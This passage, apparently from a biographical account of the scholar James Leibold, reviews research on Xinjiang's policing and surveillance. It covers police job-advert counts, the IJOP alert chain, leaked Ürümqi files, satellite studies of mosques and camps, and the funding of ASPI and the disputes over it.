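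Software could search some of this material, but people had to do much of the rest. Assistant police patrolled, watched camera feeds, checked identity cards and scanned phones for suspicious content. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang's predictive policing system, flags people whom officials must then investigate. In its 2018 work report, Xinjiang's government claimed "complete coverage" without blind spots, but Zenz and Leibold thought such statements overstated what digital policing could do at the time. Their assessment is a useful correction to accounts of Xinjiang that focus on technology, but it describes 2017 and early 2018, when the government was still investing heavily in replacing some of this human labour.

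### Counting police jobs

Xinjiang does not publish police numbers, but it has advertised public jobs online since 2006. For *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, Zenz and Leibold (2017) collected these notices from hundreds of regional websites. Each notice listed the number and type of posts, and often the residence, ethnicity and education required of applicants. Zenz and Leibold counted 6,876 security-related posts from 2006 to 2008, 15,841 from 2009 to 2011, and 31,687 in 2016 alone.

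The kind of police changed along with the number. After the Ürümqi riots the government advertised for special units with sub-machine guns and bulletproof vests. In 2012 it turned to small, mostly rural police sub-stations and began hiring assistant police on temporary contracts. Most of the 2016 posts were for "convenience police stations", which were street-corner stations of a type Chen had introduced in Tibet. Residents could charge a phone or find an umbrella there, and the officers kept watch on the neighbourhood.

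In September 2017, China Brief reported 90,866 posts advertised between August 2016 and July 2017. The longer paper gave a higher figure of 100,680 for Chen's first twelve months, compared with 64,505 in the whole decade before. Totals for earlier years also differ somewhat between publications, partly because the first count left out the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a large paramilitary organisation that runs farms and towns, while the September count included it.

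In 2012, 71 per cent of advertised sub-station posts were in areas where Uyghurs made up at least 40 per cent of the population. Under Chen the equivalent share of all security posts was 35.5 per cent, so the new police covered Han districts too. A Han interviewee whose family had lived in the north for three generations said that even Han there were desperate to leave. The adverts show where the government wanted officers but not whom those officers stopped, so the police may still have treated Uyghurs and Han very differently.

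The government also advertised police posts faster than it could fill them, so the advertisements overstate the number of police hired. In the first article, Zenz and Leibold thought that 80 to 90 per cent of posts were usually filled. In the September notes, a sample of twelve assistant police intakes from 2017 filled an average of 63 per cent of posts, and some intakes for convenience stations filled only about 40 per cent.

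This matters for their best-known estimate, which put Xinjiang at 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. They guessed that Xinjiang had 21,480 officers in 2007, assuming three-quarters of the national average per head. They then added 75 per cent of the police posts advertised from 2008 to August 2017 and subtracted 3 per cent a year for retirement, death and other losses, which gave a total of 112,886 officers.

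If the 63 per cent rate is used throughout, the same method gives a little over 400 police per 100,000 people. That is still about twice the national estimate, but no longer above the 453 they cited for East Germany in 1989. The national figure in the 2018 text is also slightly off, because 2.625 million police in a population of about 1.38 billion is roughly 190 per 100,000, not 212. This correction would make Xinjiang stand out slightly more. The finding that Xinjiang had become unusually heavily policed is therefore sound, but its exact ranking is unreliable. They themselves warned that the comparison with East Germany could not measure surveillance or coercive power, since it left out the Stasi, the secret police. Their own count also omitted China's Ministry of State Security and the paramilitary People's Armed Police.

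Comparing job adverts avoids the guess about 2007. From January to September 2017, Xinjiang advertised about 301 assistant police posts per 100,000 people, compared with 7.4 in the rich coastal province of Guangdong. Such adverts are scattered and easy to miss, but missing ones could not plausibly account for a fortyfold difference.

There is much less evidence on who took the jobs. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83.2 per cent of those hired were Uyghurs. The authors said the sample was not representative, and Kashgar is heavily Uyghur. Visitors and local contacts supported the claim that many of the new officers were from minorities, but nobody outside the government could say how many.

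Zenz and Leibold published the finished study, *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019), in *The China Quarterly*, the journal for which Leibold had planned the special issue. The journal was evidently willing to print work on Xinjiang's police, whatever the contributors to that issue had feared. *Securitizing Xinjiang* called the region "one of the most heavily policed regions in the world", a phrase later quoted in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*. The article also argued that the police jobs were themselves a form of stability maintenance, because they employed poor people whom the state regarded as a security risk.

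The two 2017 articles predicted that the policing would deepen resentment and undermine the stability it was meant to produce. By 2019 the authors accepted that known attacks had declined, but they still saw a danger of alienating both Uyghurs and Han. Claims about resentment are hard to test where people cannot safely express it. The September article did not discuss the camps, which had already opened. The adverts contained detailed information about the police but very little about mass detention.

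### Race in the police files

Leibold later used leaked documents to study daily police work more closely. In *State Racism and Surveillance in Xinjiang (People's Republic of China)*, Roche and Leibold (2022) examined police files from Ürümqi. Gerald Roche, who had also worked with Leibold on the Tibet research, and Leibold asked how surveillance "racialises" people, meaning that it turns a population into a race that the state treats as different, and whom this affects. On this view, the police apply existing ethnic categories and also help shape them by repeatedly checking some people and recording them as a threat.

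The argument returns to a question from Leibold's first books, but now concerns police files rather than fossils and legends. Police files can do much more immediate harm to the people they describe than national histories can.

Roche and Leibold took their concept of state racism from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who in their reading saw racism as a technique of government common to all contemporary states. Scholarship on racism concentrates on Europe and North America, and they wanted to correct that. Comparing China with other states makes it harder to dismiss racism there as a Western notion or to treat it as peculiar to China. But if every state is racist in this sense, the concept cannot by itself explain why China built mass camps in Xinjiang and most states with racist policing did not. Explaining that requires the more specific history of party policy, which Leibold had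 written elsewhere. The files also come from one city, where Han are dominant, and practice in the mainly Uyghur south may have been different.

### The cost of access

Leibold had dismissed the idea that the special issue would have bad consequences for its contributors. In October 2018 the Chinese authorities refused him a visa, and in 2019 they refused one to a colleague. The joint account does not give Beijing's reasons. The special issue is an unlikely cause, since it never appeared and Leibold had by then published on Xinjiang's police and spoken to the press about Chinese pressure on scholars. But the refusal makes the fear he had attributed to his colleagues look reasonable.

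His research on Tibet had also drawn threats. According to the Asian Studies Association of Australia account, a person claiming to represent the Chinese embassy in Canberra warned La Trobe's research office of unspecified consequences if the university went ahead with a project on urbanisation in Tibetan areas. Other people told colleagues in Australia and China to dissociate themselves from the project. Leibold also reported constant online trolling and cyber-attacks. He did not establish who was behind these, or whether the person who threatened the university spoke for the embassy.

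The university did not give way. According to Leibold's Shiv Nadar University profile, the project, "Urbanising Western China", ran from 2018 to 2022 with A$393,953 from the Australian Research Council. He led it with Roche and Ben Hillman, and in 2020 the three published an article on urbanisation and colonial government in Tibet.

A scholar who cannot enter China can still read job notices, budgets, speeches and leaked files. Using these documents does not expose informants to the police, and other researchers can check the work against the same sources. The documents are useful for studying what the state intends and how much it spends, but they seldom show how a family behaves when an official visits, or why a young man joins the police and then wants to leave. Loss of access therefore pushes research towards the state's view of the people it governs, even when the researcher is hostile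 to that view.

For their police studies, Zenz and Leibold had to go beyond recruitment adverts to answer some questions. They relied on residents, visiting journalists and two researchers with their own networks in Xinjiang, Darren Byler and Rune Steenberg. They learned from such contacts that some recruits hoped a uniform would protect them. Working from documents was safest for Leibold, but some of the most revealing details in the research depended on people who faced the risks that had worried Erie and Joniak-Lüthi.

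Researchers also cannot count on the documents remaining available. Xinjiang put its job notices online to appear more transparent, and it can take them down again. The Kizilsu policeman posted about being threatened with a camp in February 2018, and the link no longer worked by the time Zenz cited the post in his testimony that September.

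## The Xinjiang Data Project at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute

While keeping his post at La Trobe, Leibold became a non-resident senior fellow at the International Cyber Policy Centre, part of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), where he directed the Xinjiang Data Project with a team of six. From 2020, he had the staff to collect documents quickly and in bulk, which his research required because officials could take them down. Biographies give different dates for his time as director. One lists 2019–22, while his profile at Shiv Nadar University lists 2020–22 in one place and 2020–23 in another.

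The project's website opened in September 2020. According to the profile, the team produced an interactive map of the re-education camps, a chart of Xinjiang's government and eight research reports. The report with the most detail on how surveillance worked is *The Architecture of Repression* (2021), which Leibold wrote with Daria Impiombato and Vicky Xiuzhong Xu, a Chinese-Australian journalist and policy analyst.

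### How an alert reached a household

By 2021 researchers had described the camps and the police in some detail, but knew much less about which offices and officials ran them. Xu, Leibold and Impiombato drew on thousands of Chinese-language sources, including budget documents scraped from government websites. They published an 82-page report and an interactive chart of more than 170 offices involved in governing Xinjiang over seven years. The offices include the Forestry Bureau, which looked after the accounts of Kashgar City's camps for a year. They summarised the findings in *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021) on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist.

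The authors profiled 170 offices, which is not an estimate of how many took part. The report's notes, republished by China Digital Times, describe the chart as an illustrative snapshot. The authors also collected information on more than 440 party secretaries who had served in Xinjiang since 2014. In September 2021, no county party secretary was Uyghur, according to The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*.

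Their most revealing source was a set of leaked records from a large Ürümqi police database. The journalist Yael Grauer, who had written about the database for The Intercept in January 2021, gave the records to ASPI. The researchers could then trace what happened after the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) flagged someone.

The process started with data from the IJOP, which Human Rights Watch (2019) called "a system of systems". It combines information from petrol stations, street checkpoints, security cameras and the controlled entrances of schools and housing compounds, and issues an alert when it detects something considered unusual.

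The alert then went through the Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the party committee that oversees the police, prosecutors and courts. The authors found that the commission ran the IJOP through a new body, the Counterterrorism and Stability Maintenance Command. It sent "micro clues" as push notifications to the police and neighbourhood committees. A clue could be an unexpected visitor, a phone call from overseas or someone else's car. Elsewhere in China the commission mostly coordinates other agencies, so The Japan Times (2021) described its role in Xinjiang as unusually hands-on.

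The neighbourhood committee, nominally a voluntary service organisation, handled the next stage with the police and the cadres who visited or stayed in Uyghur homes, an arrangement the authors called the "Trinity" mechanism. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* describes its two daily meetings. At the "morning dispatch", officials assigned home visits and investigations. At the "evening evaluation", they decided how to act on the results, including whether to send anyone for re-education. People released from the camps returned to the same committee's supervision.

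The software matched records and produced a name. Officials had decided what behaviour was suspicious, and other officials visited the home, judged the answers and chose the consequences. In 2018, for example, the IJOP sent Ürümqi police an order to investigate a WeChat group that offered free travel. The police picked up a Uyghur man who had never heard of the group, and noted that they did not suspect him of anything. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped him much, because they still confiscated his phone and put his household under watch, apparently over his sister's religious activities some months before.

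Other researchers have confirmed much of this account. Human Rights Watch first reported on the IJOP in February 2018, using procurement documents. It then obtained a copy of the app that police and officials used to communicate with the system, and "reverse engineered" it to find out which people and behaviour it targeted. Neither study depended on the Ürümqi files. There is less support for the finding that the commission ran the IJOP through the new command. The Uyghur Human Rights Project also describes that chain of command, but it cites Xu, Leibold and Impiombato, so its account is not independent evidence.

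### Zapya and Anayit Abliz

*The Architecture of Repression* reports that the authorities flagged 1,869,310 Uyghurs and other residents between July 2016 and June 2017 for using Zapya, an app that sends files directly from one phone to another. Xinjiang had nearly 11 million Uyghurs, so the authorities flagged at most about one in six of them.

The figure came from an earlier leak, the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs 'One by One' for Using a Mobile App* describes the IJOP bulletin, which ordered officials to investigate users individually and to put anyone they could not clear into "concentrated training". The bulletin is strong evidence of what Xinjiang's leadership wanted, but not of how many investigations took place. The documents do not show how the authorities got the data, and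 they contain no sign that the app's developer cooperated. The Chinese embassy in London called the leak "pure fabrication and fake news".

Besides relying on data, the order asked groups of neighbours, called "ten-household joint defence" groups, to help investigate Zapya users, according to the report's notes in China Digital Times. *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People*, a separate academic account from the Xinjiang Documentation Project, says that the head of one household in each group organised the other nine for security patrols, visited them to look for "abnormal issues" and recruited informants, whose reports went to the neighbourhood and then to the police.

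In 2017, officials caught Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old living in Ürümqi, using the file-sharing app Zapya and held him in a re-education camp. In November 2018 he received three years in prison for using the app and a virtual private network, according to Al Jazeera's *Xinjiang's 'architecture of repression' targets Muslim Uighurs*. Xu, Leibold and Impiombato put "sentenced" in inverted commas because his neighbourhood committee had imposed the prison term.

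While Abliz was detained, committee officials visited his family six times in one week in February 2018 to check how they behaved and whether they seemed emotionally stable. One visitor reported that his father, mother and sister were all watching television. Another noted that they were "going about their business". It is unclear whether an IJOP alert or an ordinary phone search exposed Abliz. Gene Bunin, who founded the Xinjiang Victims Database, had written about the case six months before ASPI did, but his account is separate confirmation only if he had evidence other than the same police files.

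The files also strengthen Leibold's earlier inference that local officials received detention quotas. The Ürümqi records include the case of Ekrem Imin, whom a neighbourhood police officer detained to fill a quota. Xu said in Radio Free Asia's *To say that Xinjiang is ruled by law is an absolute joke* that this was the first solid evidence of police reports acknowledging the practice. The case shows that quotas existed and led to at least one arrest, but not how many other people the police detained for the same reason.

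The authors compared the whole crackdown to the mass political campaigns of the Mao era, with their show trials, public denunciations and loyalty pledges. The comparison explains why so many unlikely offices took part, but it is less helpful in explaining why Uyghurs suffered so much more than others, since the authors also describe Xinjiang's neighbourhood controls as part of a national effort to strengthen the party at the lowest level. Xu told Radio Free Asia that other parts of China had increasingly adopted the Trinity mechanism, especially during the pandemic.

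### Mosques and camps from above

The team used satellite images to study places they could not visit. For *Cultural Erasure* (2020), Nathan Ruser, Leibold, Kelsey Munro and Tilla Hoja examined a sample of 533 mosques in images from before and after the crackdown began. They found that 170 had been demolished and 175 damaged, for instance by the removal of a dome or minaret. They extrapolated from this sample to the official total of more than 24,000 mosques, which produced the estimate in The Strategist's *Policy, Guns and Money* that the authorities had destroyed or damaged some 16,000 mosques, about 65 per cent, in three years.

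The estimate depends on how well the sampled mosques represent the rest. A mosque with a dome is easier to find from above than a plain village prayer hall, and it has more features for officials to remove. If such buildings were overrepresented, the true share could be lower. But satellite images cannot show that officials have locked a mosque or turned it into a shop, so the method also misses some losses. The finding that the destruction was widespread is much more certain than the exact total. China's foreign ministry called the report "pure slander".

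The team also mapped 380 detention facilities that the authorities had built or expanded since 2017. A month earlier, BuzzFeed News had published its own search, which identified more than 260 fortified compounds by examining places that the Chinese company Baidu had blanked out on its maps. The two teams were not counting quite the same thing, but both found construction on a very large scale. Images show walls, watchtowers and building dates, but not how many people are inside or on what legal grounds. Journalists from the Associated Press later entered the detention centre at Dabancheng, near Ürümqi, and estimated that it had room for at least 10,000 people.

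### Labour, births and DNA

*Uyghurs for Sale* (2020), which Leibold wrote with Xu, Ruser, Munro and Danielle Cave, estimated that the authorities had moved more than 80,000 Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China between 2017 and 2019. The workers lived apart from others, took Mandarin and ideology classes after their shifts and could not practise their religion. The report said these conditions strongly suggested forced labour, although its estimate counts people transferred and does not show what pressure each of them faced.

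In *Family De-planning* (2021), Ruser and Leibold found that Xinjiang's birth rate had fallen by nearly half between 2017 and 2019. China's own statistics show this drop, from about 15.9 births per thousand people to 8.1. Ruser and Leibold blamed a coercive campaign, while Chinese officials credited the defeat of religious extremism and the equal enforcement of family planning rules.

Leibold and Emile Dirks studied a police programme to collect DNA from men and boys across China, most of whom were not suspected of any crime. They estimated in 2020 that the police were seeking samples from 35 to 70 million males, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the country's total. The range is wide because the police had published little. A sample from one man helps the police identify his male relatives, so they do not need to test everyone.

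### Who paid and who objected

Most of the project's money came from the United States. Leibold's profile lists a grant of US$1,054,505 for 2020 to 2022 from the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. The British foreign ministry paid A$116,770 for *The Architecture of Repression*, and the profile also lists £10,000 from the British embassy in Beijing.

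The American grant was for documenting Chinese human rights abuses in Xinjiang and the repression of Uyghurs abroad, so the funder knew in advance roughly what kind of finding it would get. Such a brief affects which questions a team asks, though not what a photograph of a demolished mosque shows. The China Project noted that, by October 2021, the Associated Press had reported fewer visible signs of the police state in Xinjiang. A team with this brief had less reason to investigate that change than to look for new abuses.

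Radio Free Asia, which described ASPI as independent and non-partisan, is a broadcaster funded by the US government. Leibold was an outside evaluator of its Uyghur service in 2024.

Chinese officials mostly attacked the institute and seldom addressed specific findings. The foreign ministry dismissed *The Architecture of Repression* as "slanderous rhetoric". News reports on the study also quoted the spokesman Zhao Lijian calling the human rights issues in Xinjiang "an outright political conspiracy", but he had said this the day before publication, in response to a speech by President Biden.

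In March 2025 another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that ASPI served the American agencies and arms manufacturers that funded it. *Australian anti-China think tank decried* (Zhao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported her remarks and cited figures from *The Wall Street Journal*. US government grants had provided about 10 to 12 per cent of ASPI's funding, but about 70 per cent of the money for its China research since 2019. ASPI's defenders and critics can each quote an accurate figure, but the larger one is more relevant to the Xinjiang work.

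Some Australians objected too. The Australian Citizens Party's *Independent legal analyst shreds ASPI's Uyghur 'forced labour' claims* accused *Uyghurs for Sale* of fraudulent methods. The party, a small and openly hostile critic, recast a finding about conditions that suggested forced labour as a claim of mass enslavement. David Brophy, a historian of the Uyghurs at the University of Sydney, is harder to dismiss because he has also condemned Beijing's repression in Xinjiang. In *China Panic* (2021), he criticised the hawkish turn in Australian policy and argued that rivalry with China was a poor basis for defending human rights.

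*The Architecture of Repression* was closely tied to policy. In response to it, the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a group of legislators from many countries, asked ASPI for its list of officials so that governments could consider sanctions. The request was consistent with the authors' wish for the people responsible to face scrutiny, but it meant that a mistaken name could have had serious consequences.

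ASPI responded to questions about its funding by saying that it discloses all of it, and ASPI (2024) promised to keep doing so. Axios' *Mapping repression in China's Xinjiang region* (2021) reported that ASPI also opened its databases of offices and officials to other researchers. Opening the databases is the better response to doubts about accuracy, because readers who distrust the funder can check the evidence. Working with a think tank also gave Leibold the wider audience he wanted for such findings, but that does not settle who should fund the work.

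The strongest praise for ASPI's Uyghur research came from Peter Varghese, a former senior Australian official who reviewed government funding for national security think tanks in 2024. He called the research "a textbook example of the sophisticated use of open sources", a line that even Strategic Analysis Australia's *Varghese review will kill off fair, open policy debate* quoted with approval. Varghese had little reason to flatter ASPI, which disliked his review. The Strategist's *Varghese review will undermine think tank independence* (2024) compared his fourteen recommendations to the fourteen grievances that the Chinese embassy had issued in 2020, one of which was the funding of ASPI. His description of the research fits the satellite work and the budget documents well, but it fits the story of Anayit Abliz less well because that came from leaked police files.

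### After the grant

The last ASPI report in Leibold's list of publications is *Cultivating Friendly Forces* (2022), written with Lin Li, which studies the party's influence among people from Xinjiang living abroad. The American grant ended the same year. The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, after Congress did not renew its mandate.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration paused foreign assistance, and ASPI suspended some of its China research, according to Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump's cuts bite*. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing industry site citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put ASPI's loss at US$1.2 million and said the money came from the aid agency USAID, whereas Capital Brief named the State Department. Wong (2025), in *US Foreign Aid Suspension Is Making Scrutiny of China Even Harder*, reported that other non-profit groups that lost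 American money were also halting research, on subjects from human rights abuses to business conditions.

The main grant for the project Leibold had directed had already run out, so the freeze did not end the project, but it did make updates harder to pay for. The existing reports remain useful as a record of events up to about 2022, but a map of camps becomes less reliable each year unless someone checks new images and finds out which sites have closed, become prisons or changed hands.
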